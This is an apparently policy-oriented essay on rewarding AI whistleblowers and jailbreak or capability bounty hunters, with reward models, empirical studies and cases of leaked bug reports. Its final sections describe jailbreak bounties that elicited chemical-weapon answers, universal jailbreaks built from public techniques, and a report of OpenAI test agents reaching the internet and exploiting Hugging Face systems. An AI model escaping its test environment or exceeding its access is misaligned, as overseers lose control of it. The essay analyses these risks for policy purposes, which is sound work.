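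An office with its own budget would have no fine to take a percentage of, so it would have to decide what each disclosure was worth. It could consider how severe the danger was, whether the government already knew, and how much time the warning gained. These are much harder to measure than the size of a fine, so payments would be as hard to predict as rewards under vague bounty rules. A published minimum, such as $200,000 for any verified report of a capability on a fixed list, would make them more predictable.

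LawAI argues for a designated government channel for AI disclosures, but not for paying people who use it. It suggests giving the work to an agency used to handling sensitive information about AI, and considered the Bureau of Industry and Security the natural choice at the time. The chips bill would give the same bureau investigators, a reward fund and a secure website for reports. Congress could later extend the rewards to disclosures about dangerous capabilities, but it would have to add other money to the fund, which would take in only fines.

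Private donors could set up a fund without waiting for Congress. It could pay employees' legal costs, replace lost equity or give a prize to someone whose disclosure proved important. With $20 million, it could have covered ten people with as much at stake as Kokotajlo. It could also pay for lawful disclosures that embarrassed a government, which a government office might be reluctant to do.

A private fund cannot force a company to hand over documents or promise anyone immunity. If it offers money for confidential files, the company may accuse it of buying trade secrets or encouraging employees to break their contracts. The fund would be safer if it paid only people who had made a lawful disclosure to the government, and never took possession of the files. It would still need some way to confirm what the person had reported, perhaps through a lawyer whom both sides trusted. To persuade a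 frightened employee to come forward, the fund would have to promise the reward in advance, but that would look more like an offer to buy secrets than an unexpected prize would.

### Fine-insured bounties

Robin Hanson, an economist, devised *fine-insured bounties* as a general way to enforce laws. The state sets a large fine for a violation and gives the money to whoever proves that it happened. Everyone subject to the law must carry insurance that would pay the fine. For AI, the scheme might work like this:

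1. A legislature defines a violation, such as hiding a test result that shows a model can give serious help with a biological weapon. It sets the fine at $500 million.
2. Each developer must buy insurance for that amount before it may train or release advanced models.
3. Anyone, including an employee, may bring evidence of a violation to a court.
4. If the court is convinced, the insurer pays $500 million to the person who brought the evidence.

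The insurance makes large fines collectible, since a small developer could never pay $500 million by itself. It also gives a private insurer a reason to supervise the developer. If the insurer thinks there is a 2% chance each year that someone will prove a violation, its expected cost is 0.02 × $500 million = $10 million a year, and it will charge at least that much. If inspections and better record-keeping reduce the chance to 0.5%, the expected cost falls to $2.5 million, so the insurer can offer a discount of up to $7.5 million to a developer that lets inspectors in.

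A fine-insured bounty would also pay far more than existing law does. On a $500 million fine, it would pay the whole amount, while the SEC would pay $50 million to $150 million. A manager who wanted to hide a test result would have to worry that anyone who had seen it might report it, which could deter the violation but might also make colleagues distrust one another.

Hanson's mechanism still requires a violation. If the company reports the test result promptly and then releases the model lawfully, there is no fine, and LawAI's employee still gets nothing. A legislature could make the release itself a violation, but a court would then have to measure how much the model helps, as the judge of a capability bounty would. With $500 million at stake, both sides would hire experts to dispute the measurement. US courts can also strike down fines that are grossly out of proportion to the offence,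 so a fine for late paperwork would have to be much smaller than one for concealing a danger.

An insurer saves money by preventing a violation, but once one has happened, it loses $500 million if anyone finds out, so it has as much reason as the developer to hide it. A legislature could reduce this problem by charging much less when the developer or insurer reports the violation first. The reduced charge would still have to leave enough money to reward an employee who was about to come forward. Otherwise, the company could confess just in time to deprive that person of the reward.

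## Do rewards make insiders come forward, and how large must they be?

The United States has paid informants long enough for researchers to measure the effects. When courts made rewards under the False Claims Act more valuable, people brought more fraud cases, and slightly more of the cases succeeded. Yet few whistleblowers say they acted for money, and an AI company's employee may have far more to lose than most people in these studies. For a reward from a programme like the SEC's to cover a loss of $2 million, the fine might have to be about $67 million, far above the maximum fines in California's and New York's AI laws.

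### What whistleblowers say about their motives

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines why people came forward. It uses 30 cases drawn at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a US organisation. The cases date from 1978 to 2020, and the most common kinds of wrongdoing were fraud and safety violations.

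Beri typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work. Each possible motive was marked yes, no or unclear. Because people tend to describe their own motives flatteringly, Beri compared several accounts of each case and also considered colleagues who had stayed silent. The ranges below show how much the unclear cases could change each figure.

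| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| At least partly moral motive | 87% or more |
| Grudge | 33% or more |
| Financial motive | 27% |
| Fear of retaliation | 43–83% |
| Doubt that anyone would act on the report | 40–83% |
| Actual retaliation | 57–67% |
| Damage to career | 43–57% |
| Benefit to career | 17–30% |

The 27% is eight of the 30 whistleblowers, and only five of those eight hoped for money from outside their own organisation. Money could have been the only motive for just one, Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. But only four of the 30 used an official channel that could have paid them, so the low figure is weak evidence of what a reward would do. The sample is also so small that the true share among notable whistleblowers could easily be as low as 14% or as high as 44%.

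A more serious limit is that the sample contains only famous cases in which someone spoke up and succeeded, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. If most of the colleagues who stayed silent also thought the conduct was wrong, conscience can't explain why one person reported it and the others didn't. Finding out what would have persuaded the others requires data on them, but silent witnesses are rarely identified.

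For *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) interviewed 26 of the 42 whistleblowers in 17 False Claims Act cases against drug companies. All 26 had received a reward, and the median was $3 million after lawyers' fees and taxes. All said the money had not motivated them to take part. The motives they gave were integrity, public safety, justice and the fear of taking the blame themselves.

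They may have wanted to look good, as the study acknowledges. But only six had set out to bring this kind of lawsuit. The others had gone to a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or had followed the advice of family and friends. In such cases the reward may lead to a lawsuit by motivating the lawyer, even if the whistleblower never thinks about the money. The law firm Akin Gump, which wants to limit the rewards, points out in a paper that whistleblowers' lawyers have earned millions of dollars, which gives them a strong incentive to look for clients.

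The cases took 4.9 years on average. Of the 22 whistleblowers who had worked for the companies they reported, 18 described pressure from their employer, and only two worked in the drug industry afterwards. One lost a home, a rental house, several cars and a pension. Most of the 26 whistleblowers thought the payment was small for the time and damage involved, though 22 of the 26 still felt they had done something important. People whose cases failed probably fared worse.

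### What changed when rewards rose

Interviews can't show what the same people would have done without a reward. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) offers a better test, based on differences between US court regions. Each region has its own appeals court, whose rulings bind the trial courts below it. In 1994, 2002 and 2007, three appeals courts made False Claims Act cases more lucrative in their regions. One limited the government's power to block settlements, another let whistleblowers claim more than they had first alleged, and the third allowed penalties far above the government's loss.

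The researchers compared those regions with the rest of the country, using more than 5,000 lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012. After the rulings, trial courts in the affected regions received 6.9% more lawsuits. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case, which suggests it found more worth pursuing. The share of cases it joined rose by 3.2%, and the share that ended in a settlement by 3%. If the extra money had mainly attracted baseless claims, these shares should have fallen.

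This is good evidence that money matters, but the increase is modest. The rulings also made an existing reward more valuable, so we can't infer from them what happens when a government introduces a new one.

A reward can work without anyone claiming it if companies behave better because they fear a report. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, looked for this effect after the SEC's programme began in 2011. The programme covered all US public companies at once, which left no obvious comparison group. But 17 states and the District of Columbia already had laws that could reward people for reporting financial fraud at companies in which the state's pension fund had invested. Those companies had faced the risk of paid whistleblowers for years, so they could be compared with companies newly exposed to it.

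Berger and Lee found that the estimated probability of fraud fell by 12% to 22% at the newly exposed companies, relative to the others. They estimated that probability from warning signs in company accounts rather than by counting actual frauds. The SEC's programme also forbade retaliation, so money may not explain the whole effect. But the older state laws deterred more fraud where they gave whistleblowers stronger financial incentives, which suggests money is at least part of the explanation.

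*Whistleblowing* (Schmolke and Utikal, 2016) found in a laboratory experiment that rewards, fines for staying silent and even a simple command to report all made people more likely to report misconduct.

### Givati's model

*A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2016) examines how large a reward should be, using a model in which an employer may break the law and an employee may report the employer, truthfully or falsely. Reporting harms the employee personally, for example through lost friends, poor health or worse job prospects.

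A simplified version shows how the model works. A company gains G by breaking the law and pays a fine F if someone exposes it. If q is the chance of that happening, the company obeys the law when

q × F ≥ G

An employee who cares only about money reports when p × R > C, where p is the chance that the report succeeds, R is the reward and C is what reporting costs the employee. A larger reward persuades employees with higher costs to report, which raises q.

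Suppose a company would gain $20 million from a violation that carries a $100 million fine. It will obey if the chance of paying the fine is at least 20%. One employee knows about the violation, and half of all true reports succeed, so the chance that this employee reports it must be at least 40%. The company doesn't know what reporting would cost the employee, but any amount from zero to $5 million is equally likely, so there is a 40% chance that the cost is below $2 million. If the reward is paid only when a report succeeds, it must be at least $4 million to make reporting worthwhile at a cost of $2 million.

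The required reward changes with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Chance of punishment needed | Chance of a report needed | Reward needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20% | 40% | $4 million |
| The company's gain is $40 million | 40% | 80% | $8 million |
| Personal costs run from zero to $10 million | 20% | 40% | $8 million |
| An honest company has a 10% chance of paying the fine | 30% | 60% | $6 million |

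The last row reflects Givati's result that if false reports sometimes succeed, a company gains less by being honest, so the chance of punishing real violations has to rise to compensate.

The reward shouldn't rise without limit. *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* concludes that when reporting would harm the whistleblower very badly, it is better to offer nothing and accept that some companies will break the law, because the whistleblower's suffering also counts as a loss to society. It reaches the same conclusion when false reports are very likely to succeed, because a reward large enough to deter violations would also tempt people to lie. Beri and Baker cite Givati only for the finding that rewards should rise up to a point. The argument for offering nothing may hold for minor violations such as late paperwork, but it is much weaker when the violation could help someone kill thousands of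 people.

Givati (2017), in *Of Snitches and Riches*, adds that rewards may need to be larger for minor violations than for serious ones, because the law often punishes minor ones so lightly that only a high chance of detection would deter anyone. Young employees at a start-up may also need larger rewards than car workers close to retirement, since they have more of their careers to lose. The official criteria for SEC awards include none of the model's three factors: the violator's gain, the whistleblower's losses and the chance of success.

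Rewards can make up for small fines only up to a point. If a company expects to earn $500 million by releasing a model and the maximum fine is $1 million, no reward will deter it, because even a certain fine would cost less than waiting. An insider's report could still warn the government.

Rewards must also stay below the fine, as Beri and Baker explain. If the fine were $10 million and the reward $12 million, a company could break the law, have an employee report it, and split the $2 million profit with the employee. Hanson's fine-insured bounties would be especially vulnerable because the insurer pays the fine. A company and an employee could stage a violation and split the entire reward, unless the insurer could recover its money from them.

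Very large rewards might reduce reporting. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model by Zheng and Nan. In the model, a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it. If the reward is too large, the manager says nothing, and the defect remains. AI companies could respond to large rewards in the same way, by showing dangerous test results to fewer people.

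### What a $2 million loss would require

Suppose an employee expects to lose $2 million by reporting a violation, about as much as Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI. The employee would receive 30% of any fine, and there is a one in ten chance that the report leads to one. The expected reward covers the loss if

0.10 × 0.30 × F ≥ $2 million

so the fine must be at least $66.7 million. The reward itself would be $20 million, ten times the loss, because nine times out of ten the employee would get nothing.

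The answer depends heavily on the two percentages:

| Chance that the report leads to a fine | Fine needed with a 10% share | Fine needed with a 30% share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $40 million | $13 million |
| 1 in 10 | $200 million | $67 million |
| 1 in 100 | $2 billion | $667 million |

A 30% share is optimistic for a $20 million award. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency presumes 30% only if the award is unlikely to exceed $5 million. A one-in-ten chance of success may be too low for an employee with good documents, since slightly under 30% of the lawsuits studied by Dey and colleagues ended in a settlement. But even a successful report may not pay, as in one 2025 case where the SEC approved an award but the whistleblower got nothing because the agency had not yet collected any money.

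Delaying the reward raises the required fine. If the money arrives after five years and the employee discounts future money by 5% a year, the fine must be about $85 million. But the employee may not lose the $2 million. If the chance of losing it is 60%, a fine of $40 million is enough without the delay. The fine can also be smaller if the employee would give up $500,000 for a clear conscience.

If the main AI laws gave whistleblowers 30% of the fine, the rewards would be:

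| Law | Maximum fine | Reward | Expected reward at 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | $1 million per violation | $300,000 | $30,000 |
| RAISE Act (New York), later violations | $3 million | $900,000 | $90,000 |
| EU AI Act, smaller developer | €15 million | €4.5 million | €450,000 |
| EU AI Act, developer with €10 billion in turnover | €300 million | €90 million | €9 million |

Only the last row covers a $2 million loss. With the SEC's $1 million threshold, even the $300,000 in the first row would disappear.

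Giving whistleblowers a larger share of the fine can't solve this problem, although Beri and Baker suggest giving AI whistleblowers more than 30% if fines stay small. Even if the employee received the entire fine, it would have to be $20 million to cover the expected loss at a one in ten chance of a reward. All but the last of the maximum fines in the table are lower than that. Lawmakers who want rewards to cover such losses therefore have to raise the fines, pay rewards from another source or reduce what whistleblowers lose. If a ban on taking back equity cut the expected loss to $500,000, the fine needed at a 30% share would fall from $67 million to $17 million.

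A cap could also make rewards too small to persuade these employees to come forward. The Akin Gump paper argues that a maximum of $15 million would be incentive enough under the False Claims Act. A one-in-ten chance of receiving that maximum is worth $1.5 million on average, which is less than the employee's loss.

For most whistleblowers, the expected reward appears to exceed the lost income. Dey and colleagues estimate that whistleblowers under the False Claims Act earn $5,500 to $6,500 a year less than similar colleagues, while the average expected reward is about $140,000, enough to cover more than 20 years of that loss. But they measured income by the median for the whistleblower's neighbourhood, so someone who lost half their salary and stayed in the same house would appear to have lost nothing. They may therefore underestimate the loss.

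### False reports

A few people can account for many of the useless tips that critics of rewards often point to. In fiscal year 2024, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and rewarded 47 people. Two people sent more than 14,000 of those tips, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024), and everyone else sent about 11,000. In 2025, the same two people sent about 12,000 of roughly 27,000 tips, and 48 people received awards, according to the SEC.

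We can't tell from these figures how many tips were false, because awards usually come years after the tip, and a true report may earn nothing if the fine is too small or the SEC already knew. The SEC still has to read every tip, and Beri and Baker cite criticism that its whistleblower office has only 30 to 50 staff. The agency can permanently bar people who make three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five people in 2025, but this rule doesn't apply to frivolous tips.

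False reports do the most harm when they succeed, because an honest company that expects to be fined anyway has less reason to obey the law. Spagnolo, Buccirossi and Immordino write in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* that fraudulent reports have not been a major problem in several US programmes. Their model implies that larger rewards should come with tougher penalties for lying, and that neither works without accurate courts. But tough penalties might frighten an honest employee who isn't sure what a test result means.

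Laws that protect whistleblowers without paying them can also attract false reports. In a laboratory game in *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection* (Wallmeier 2023), a manager could steal money from a third person while an employee watched. The employee could report the manager, and the manager could later share money with the employee or take some away. In some rounds, any report, true or false, protected the employee from losing money. This protection led to more honest reports and less theft, but also to more false reports.

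Tips about AI may be harder to check than tips about fraud. Investigators can compare a claim about false sales figures with bank records, but checking a claim that a model gives dangerous help with biology may require a biologist and access to the model. An AI office could make this easier by asking tipsters for details it could check with the company, such as the date of a test and the model version, which would also help screen out invented reports.

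### Crowding out

Experiments disagree on whether a reward makes people less willing to report out of conscience. Wallmeier, cited by Beri and Baker, summarises two of them. In a laboratory experiment, Butler and colleagues found that money increased reporting and did little to weaken other motives. In a field experiment, Fiorin found that employees in the education system became less willing to report absent colleagues when they would be paid for reporting and the colleague would face consequences.

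The difference may come from whom people have to report. Taking money to get a colleague into trouble can feel like betrayal, while reporting a company's concealed test result may not. But the AI industry is small, and a damaging report could reduce the value of colleagues' shares, so a paid whistleblower might still lose friends. Colleagues may suspect greed even if the whistleblower never applies for the money.

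*Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards* found that rewards discouraged some people from reporting, but surprisingly, the effect was weaker among those who cared more about others. Kesselheim and colleagues' interviews are also somewhat reassuring, since their whistleblowers described strong moral motives in a system that pays millions. But the sample would not have included people whom the reward had put off.

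Minimum thresholds may do more harm than rewards. In one experiment, participants, who included auditors and accountants, thought a prompt report was less likely when a reward existed but the fraud was too small to qualify. The offer seemed to make them consider whether reporting would pay, which in that case it wouldn't. An AI programme with a $1 million threshold could have this effect in most cases if its fines were also about $1 million. Removing the threshold, as the chip-smuggling bill does, would avoid this.

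### Waiting while the fine grows

A percentage reward may also tempt people to wait, because a longer fraud usually leads to a larger fine. In an experiment by Scheetz and Wall, telling office workers and managers about the SEC's rules appeared to make them more inclined to delay. In follow-up interviews, people seemed confused about whether awards depended on the size of the fraud or of the penalty.

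An employee who waits to report risks losing the reward to someone who reports first. The False Claims Act creates this risk by barring lawsuits that repeat an earlier one. Suppose an employee's expected reward is $2 million today and will be $2.3 million in a year if the violation continues. If there is a 20% chance that a colleague reports it in the meantime, waiting is worth only 0.8 × $2.3 million = $1.84 million. In this example, waiting is better only if the chance of a colleague reporting first is below about 13%. An employee who is the only witness does not have this reason to hurry.

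The SEC can also pay less to people who delay without a good reason, and it reduced eight awards for this in fiscal year 2025. At least two thirds of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Since few of them could have earned a reward, this doesn't show how people behave when waiting might earn them more money.

Delay could do more damage in AI than in finance, because a court can order a company to repay investors but nobody can recall a dangerous model that thousands of people have downloaded. An AI programme could pay the full share for a report made within, say, 60 days and a smaller share after that. A fixed payment for each type of disclosure would also remove the reason to wait, because waiting would not increase it.

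### Britain's case against rewards

In July 2014, Britain's two main financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, advised Parliament against paying whistleblowers. After looking at the American programmes, they reported finding no empirical evidence that rewards brought more or better information. They also argued that rewards would benefit only the few people whose reports led to large fines, would be expensive to run, and could undermine companies' internal reporting systems. They worried about malicious reports and entrapment, and expected courts to doubt witnesses who stood to gain.

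Researchers have since filled some of the gap in the evidence. Dey and colleagues found that when rewards rose, there were more cases and settlements, and the share of whistleblowers who had first complained inside the company did not fall. The regulators' point that few people benefit still holds. A programme that rewards 47 people in a year does nothing for an employee who loses their job over a true report that never leads to a fine, so rewards can't replace protection from retaliation.

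Lockhart (2024) reopened the question in *The Inside Track*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British security think tank. The paper compares American and Canadian results with the objections raised in Britain and Australia. By then the head of the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major fraud and bribery, was publicly calling for whistleblowers to be paid.

Other British authorities already paid for information. The competition regulator raised its maximum reward for exposing a cartel from £100,000 to £250,000 in 2023. In November 2025 the tax authority introduced a scheme closer to the American model. The scheme offers informants 15% to 30% of the extra tax collected in cases worth at least £1.5 million. The cartel reward would not cover a $2 million loss even if payment were certain. The tax reward could, but like the SEC's it depends on how much money the authority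 recovers.

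## Can paying for dangerous findings create more danger?

A reward that works makes more people search for ways to get dangerous help from AI systems, and some of them will succeed. The reward probably still makes the public safer if the company fixes the flaw quickly and nobody steals the report. But if nobody can fix the flaw, the main effect may be that one more person knows how to use it.

### More people get dangerous answers

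To win a jailbreak bounty, someone has to get the kind of answer that the safeguards are meant to block. In Anthropic's public test, for example, hundreds of strangers got answers about chemical weapons, though some of the answers may have been wrong.

Bounties for capabilities could cause more direct harm. Levermore's study for Rethink Priorities compares them with gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a germ more dangerous to study it. A bounty hunter trying to prove that a model can run an email scam might send the emails to real people. The professional testers at ARC Evals, now called METR, used a virtual environment when they checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself, so that any copies would stay inside it.

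Professionals can also fail to contain a test, as OpenAI did when its agents broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI Report Explains How Its AI Agents Breached Hugging Face Systems* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the agents got onto the internet during the test and exploited vulnerabilities. The test involved no bounty, but a bounty hunter working at home will probably have weaker barriers than OpenAI did.

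Software bounty programmes usually limit the harm from testing by forbidding tests on real users or on systems the business needs. An AI programme can also supply the test environment and pay for the first sign of success. A bounty hunter could then show that a model writes convincing scam emails by sending them to the organiser's test accounts.

### Thieves and staff can take the reports

A bounty programme gathers descriptions of working attacks in one place, where a thief could steal many at once. In 2015, Mozilla's *Improving Security for Bugzilla* announced that someone had stolen restricted reports from the system Mozilla uses to track software flaws, and had probably used them to attack Firefox users.

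The thief saw 185 restricted entries, according to Mozilla (2015). Of these, 110 had nothing to do with security and 22 described minor security problems. The other 53 described severe flaws, but Mozilla had already fixed 43 of them in the released browser. eWeek reported that an attacker had used one of the remaining ten to collect private data, and that Mozilla had no evidence of attacks using the other nine.

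Fast repairs therefore limit what a thief can gain. A programme that receives five serious reports a month and takes two months to fix each one will have about ten unfixed flaws on file at any time, or about 20 if each fix takes four months. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes a flood of submissions. Such a flood makes a theft more damaging if it delays the repair of real flaws.

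People who work for the programme can misuse reports too. TechTarget's *HackerOne incident raises concerns for insider threats* describes an employee who sorted incoming reports for the bounty platform HackerOne. In 2022 the employee copied other people's findings and sent them to seven customers under a false name, hoping to collect the rewards. One customer complained about an intimidating message, and HackerOne traced it to the employee.

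HackerOne found no evidence that the employee had used the reports for anything else. But a researcher at the security firm Wiz told TechTarget that the employee could have sold them to attackers. A thief who sold one report would also have been much harder to catch than one who asked seven customers for money. HackerOne responded by improving its access logs, separating customers' data more strictly and hiring more people to watch for insider threats. It also promised better screening, because the employee had passed its background, criminal-record and reference checks.

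Leaks are hard to count because an attacker may have found the same flaw independently. For example, attackers were exploiting Log4Shell about a week before it became public, and an early attack like that could come from either a leak or a separate discovery.

### Hunters may misuse their skills

Someone who learns to break safeguards for a bounty could later do it for a criminal. Alex Rice, then chief technology officer of HackerOne, told Levermore that it was "exceptionally rare" for people to learn ethical hacking and then move into crime. He added that criminal groups train their own hackers, so companies need people trained to stop them.

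Rice's company sells bounty programmes, and Levermore gives no figures to support the claim. The claim is still plausible, because skilled hunters can earn a good living legally. 22 people had each earned more than $1 million through HackerOne by 2022, but fewer than 1% of its registered accounts had ever received a cash prize. Many of the other account holders surely made little effort, but some would have gained skills without earning any income.

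The usual remedy is to offer successful hunters a lawful career, as Gray Swan does with job interviews and paid private testing. Levermore also suggests tracking the tools that AI bounty hunters build and how widely other people use them. This may matter more than tracking the hunters themselves, because anyone can copy a program that produces jailbreaks automatically, while a hunter's skills take months to learn.

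### Waiting for a better price

A researcher who expects a larger reward later has a reason to delay reporting a finding. Google's Pwnium contest gave researchers one day a year to present attacks on its Chrome software for large cash prizes. Willis (2015), in *Pwnium V*, explained that Google was ending the annual event because anyone who found a set of flaws good enough to win would very likely save it for the contest, leaving users exposed in the meantime. Researchers who waited also risked losing the prize if someone else found the same flaw.

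Google moved the prizes into its year-round bounty and raised the top reward there to $50,000. Willis describes what Google thought hunters would do, not how many flaws they held back, but Charlie Miller did hold back a Safari flaw for a year.

Officials in India had the same worry about snakes. In 1873 Edward Nicholson ran a trial in Bangalore that paid for cobras, starting at half a rupee each. The British Library's *Destruction of Venomous Snakes in India* (2012) quotes his warning that if rewards were high enough, people would bring cobras from far away and keep them "alive until required for the market".

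OpenAI's biology bounty is now also permanent, so hunters no longer have to wait for the next round, but they may still withhold a finding in the hope of a higher reward. A hunter who found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in June 2026 could have earned twice as much by keeping it secret until OpenAI doubled the reward in July, provided nobody else claimed the prize first and OpenAI didn't block the method.

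A company could remove this temptation by promising that if it raises a reward, it will pay the difference to everyone who reported a similar flaw in the previous six months. Hunters would then lose nothing by reporting early.

### Bred cobras and planted flaws

The best-known story about rewards that backfire also comes from India. British officials supposedly paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money. When the officials found out and stopped paying, the breeders released their snakes, leaving more cobras than before. Economists call this the "cobra effect".

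The evidence for the story is poor. The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) calls it apocryphal, and Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* traces it through newspapers and official records. The society, an Indian snake-rescue group, found these stages:

- **1873:** The government of Madras had paid for more than 1.25 million dead snakes in a year and cut the reward to save money. A London newspaper mentioned an allegation that people were breeding cobras, but doubted it, because wild snakes were so plentiful.
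- **1877:** The government of Bombay argued that higher rewards would encourage breeding. It cited no case of anyone doing it.
- **1887:** Naturalists whom the Bombay government consulted called breeding "highly improbable". They thought the rumour came from people who collected wild eggs and kept them until they hatched.
- **1891:** Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical official, wrote that breeding would never pay because the snakes grow too slowly.
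- **2001:** The economist Horst Siebert coined the term "cobra effect".

The society found no mention of a breeding operation or a prosecution in records from the time. Someone may still have bred cobras for money, but the story is a rumour.

A similar scheme in Hanoi is much better documented. The historian Michael Vann pieced the events together from French colonial archives and described them to Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*. In 1902 the French authorities, fearing plague, offered a few cents for each rat's tail. On the busiest day, people reported killing more than 20,000 rats. After three months, officials discovered that residents were farming rats, cutting off their tails and letting them go to breed. Smugglers were also bringing rodents into the city from the surrounding region.

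The scheme failed because people could breed more rats and because a tail didn't prove that the rat was dead. Most bounty hunters can't create weaknesses in an AI model in the same way, because the people who can do that work for the company. Bounty hunters can write new jailbreaks, but these exploit weaknesses that were already there.

An engineer could deliberately leave a gap in a filter and tell a friend, who would report it for $50,000 and share the money. The engineer could also delay fixing a gap found in internal tests until the friend had claimed the reward. The closest recorded case is the HackerOne employee, who stole finished reports, which is easier than planting flaws. An engineer with a well-paid job would also be risking a lot for a $25,000 share. A $1 million prize of the kind Levermore proposed would be much more tempting.

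Companies can bar staff and their relatives from claiming rewards, require a second person to approve every change to a safeguard, and investigate how each rewarded flaw arose. They can also keep a dated log of flaws they already know about and refuse to pay for those. But a company could avoid paying for an expensive finding by falsely claiming it was already in the log. An outside organisation that held a sealed copy of the log could check the claim.

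### Would attackers find the flaws anyway?

Levermore records a disagreement between two of the experts interviewed. Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher at ARC Evals, worried that bounty hunters would share their insights and techniques and that other people would use them. A hunter who works out how to get a model to run a scam, for example, might explain the trick to friends or post it online. Wijk thought the problem deserved more serious study.

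Rice replied that if a model can be misused in a dangerous way, well-resourced people with bad intentions will probably discover it anyway. A bounty makes it more likely that someone with good intentions finds it first.

This argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that attackers would find the flaw without help. That is more likely for a government's hackers than for an angry teenager, who might never find a jailbreak but could easily copy one. The second is that finding the flaw before attackers do helps, which requires someone to fix it. Levermore doubts that private reporting works as well for large AI models as it does for software in getting flaws fixed in time.

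Recent evidence supports Rice's first assumption for some models. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, publicly available techniques. An attacker could do the same without a bounty hunter's help. But the result also somewhat supports Wijk, since the techniques were available only because people had shared them.

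Rice's assumption is weaker for the best-protected systems. In Anthropic's first test of its filters, testers found no universal jailbreak in about 3,000 hours of work. If a group of paid testers needs thousands of hours to find a jailbreak, a lone attacker may well never find it, and a leaked report would help that attacker a great deal.

### A simple test

The two sides of this argument can be combined in a simple test. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates. For a flaw that a bounty hunter finds and reports, let

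- q be the chance that an attacker would find it unaided
- f be the chance that the report gets it fixed before an attacker uses it
- l be the added chance that an attacker learns of it through a leak

Without the bounty, the chance that an attacker gets the method is q. With it, the chance is q × (1 − f) + l, because the attacker can still find the flaw if nobody fixes it, and may also learn of it from a leak. The bounty reduces expected harm only if

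q × f > l

| | Safeguard that can be fixed | Capability of a model whose weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker finds it unaided (q) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Report leads to a fix (f) | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Added chance of a leak (l) | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| q × f | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Chance of misuse without the bounty | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of misuse with the bounty | 5% | 21% |

In the first column, the bounty cuts the chance of misuse by three quarters. In the second, it makes misuse slightly more likely, because nobody can recall the model and the report mostly adds another chance of a leak.

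The second result is easy to reverse, because a "fix" can be anything that prevents the harm, including action by someone other than the developer. If a report about a biological danger led DNA suppliers to screen their orders better, f might rise from 0.05 to 0.15. The product q × f would then be 0.03, more than the 0.02 chance of a leak. A bounty for capabilities therefore makes much more sense if the organiser has already arranged to warn people who can act on the findings.

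In terms of this test, Wijk worries that l is large, and Rice replies that q is large. If q were 0.6 in the second column, q × f would be 0.03 and the bounty would pass even without better screening.

The value of q varies between attackers. For an amateur with a 1% chance of finding the fixable flaw, q × f is 0.008, which is less than the 0.01 chance of a leak. The bounty would then reduce the danger from skilled attackers but slightly increase it from amateurs. The company could correct this by fixing the flaw sooner, since a leaked report is of little use to an attacker after the repair.

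### Do better models make bounties too risky?

Levermore thought trial bounties were worth running in 2023 but wasn't confident they would stay worthwhile as models improved. More capable models would produce more harmful results during testing, and the techniques that hunters spread would do more damage. Levermore considered it possible, but unlikely, that bounties would become too dangerous to run, and recommended a yearly review of whether progress has made testing more dangerous and how much access hunters can safely have.

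Models have since become much more dangerous to test, as the breach at Hugging Face shows. AI companies have still expanded their jailbreak bounties, but they have restricted who can take part, so the programmes are less open than those Levermore recommended. No theft of reports from a jailbreak bounty seems to have become public, but this is only mildly reassuring because the programmes are new and secretive.

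For the most serious findings, Levermore had suggested shutting off access to the model until someone fixes the problem. According to AI Frontiers, the US government did this in 2026, when it shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch because of an alleged jailbreak that helped with cyberattacks. A government can't do this with a model that people have already downloaded.

Whether a bounty is justified now seems to depend more on how easily the model's flaws can be fixed than on how capable the model is. A jailbreak bounty on a closed model can be justified even if the model is very dangerous, because the developer can change the filters or withdraw the model. Capability bounties are harder to justify. They are easiest to run on downloadable models such as Beam, but reports about those models are also the least likely to lead to a fix.

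### Paying for ideas: OpenAI's 2023 contest

OpenAI has also paid people to imagine misuse without requiring them to find a flaw in any model. Its *Preparedness Challenge*, which took entries until the end of 2023, asked people to pretend to be a malicious actor with unrestricted access to the company's text, image and speech models. They had to describe the most unusual misuse that was still probable and could be catastrophic, in a short summary and a document of up to three pages. They then had to imagine that they had joined OpenAI's Preparedness team, which studies catastrophic risks.

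OpenAI offered up to ten contest winners $25,000 each in credits for using its models. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* reports that the company received hundreds of entries in half a dozen languages. Staff graded them on technical rigour, uniqueness, scale of damage and clarity. The best entries included a proof of concept and explained what AI added compared with methods that don't use it.

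About 70% of entrants wrote about AI helping malicious people persuade others, for example through political influence or online radicalisation. Attackers will probably also think of an idea that so many people had independently, so publishing it does little harm, but the company also learns little by paying for it.

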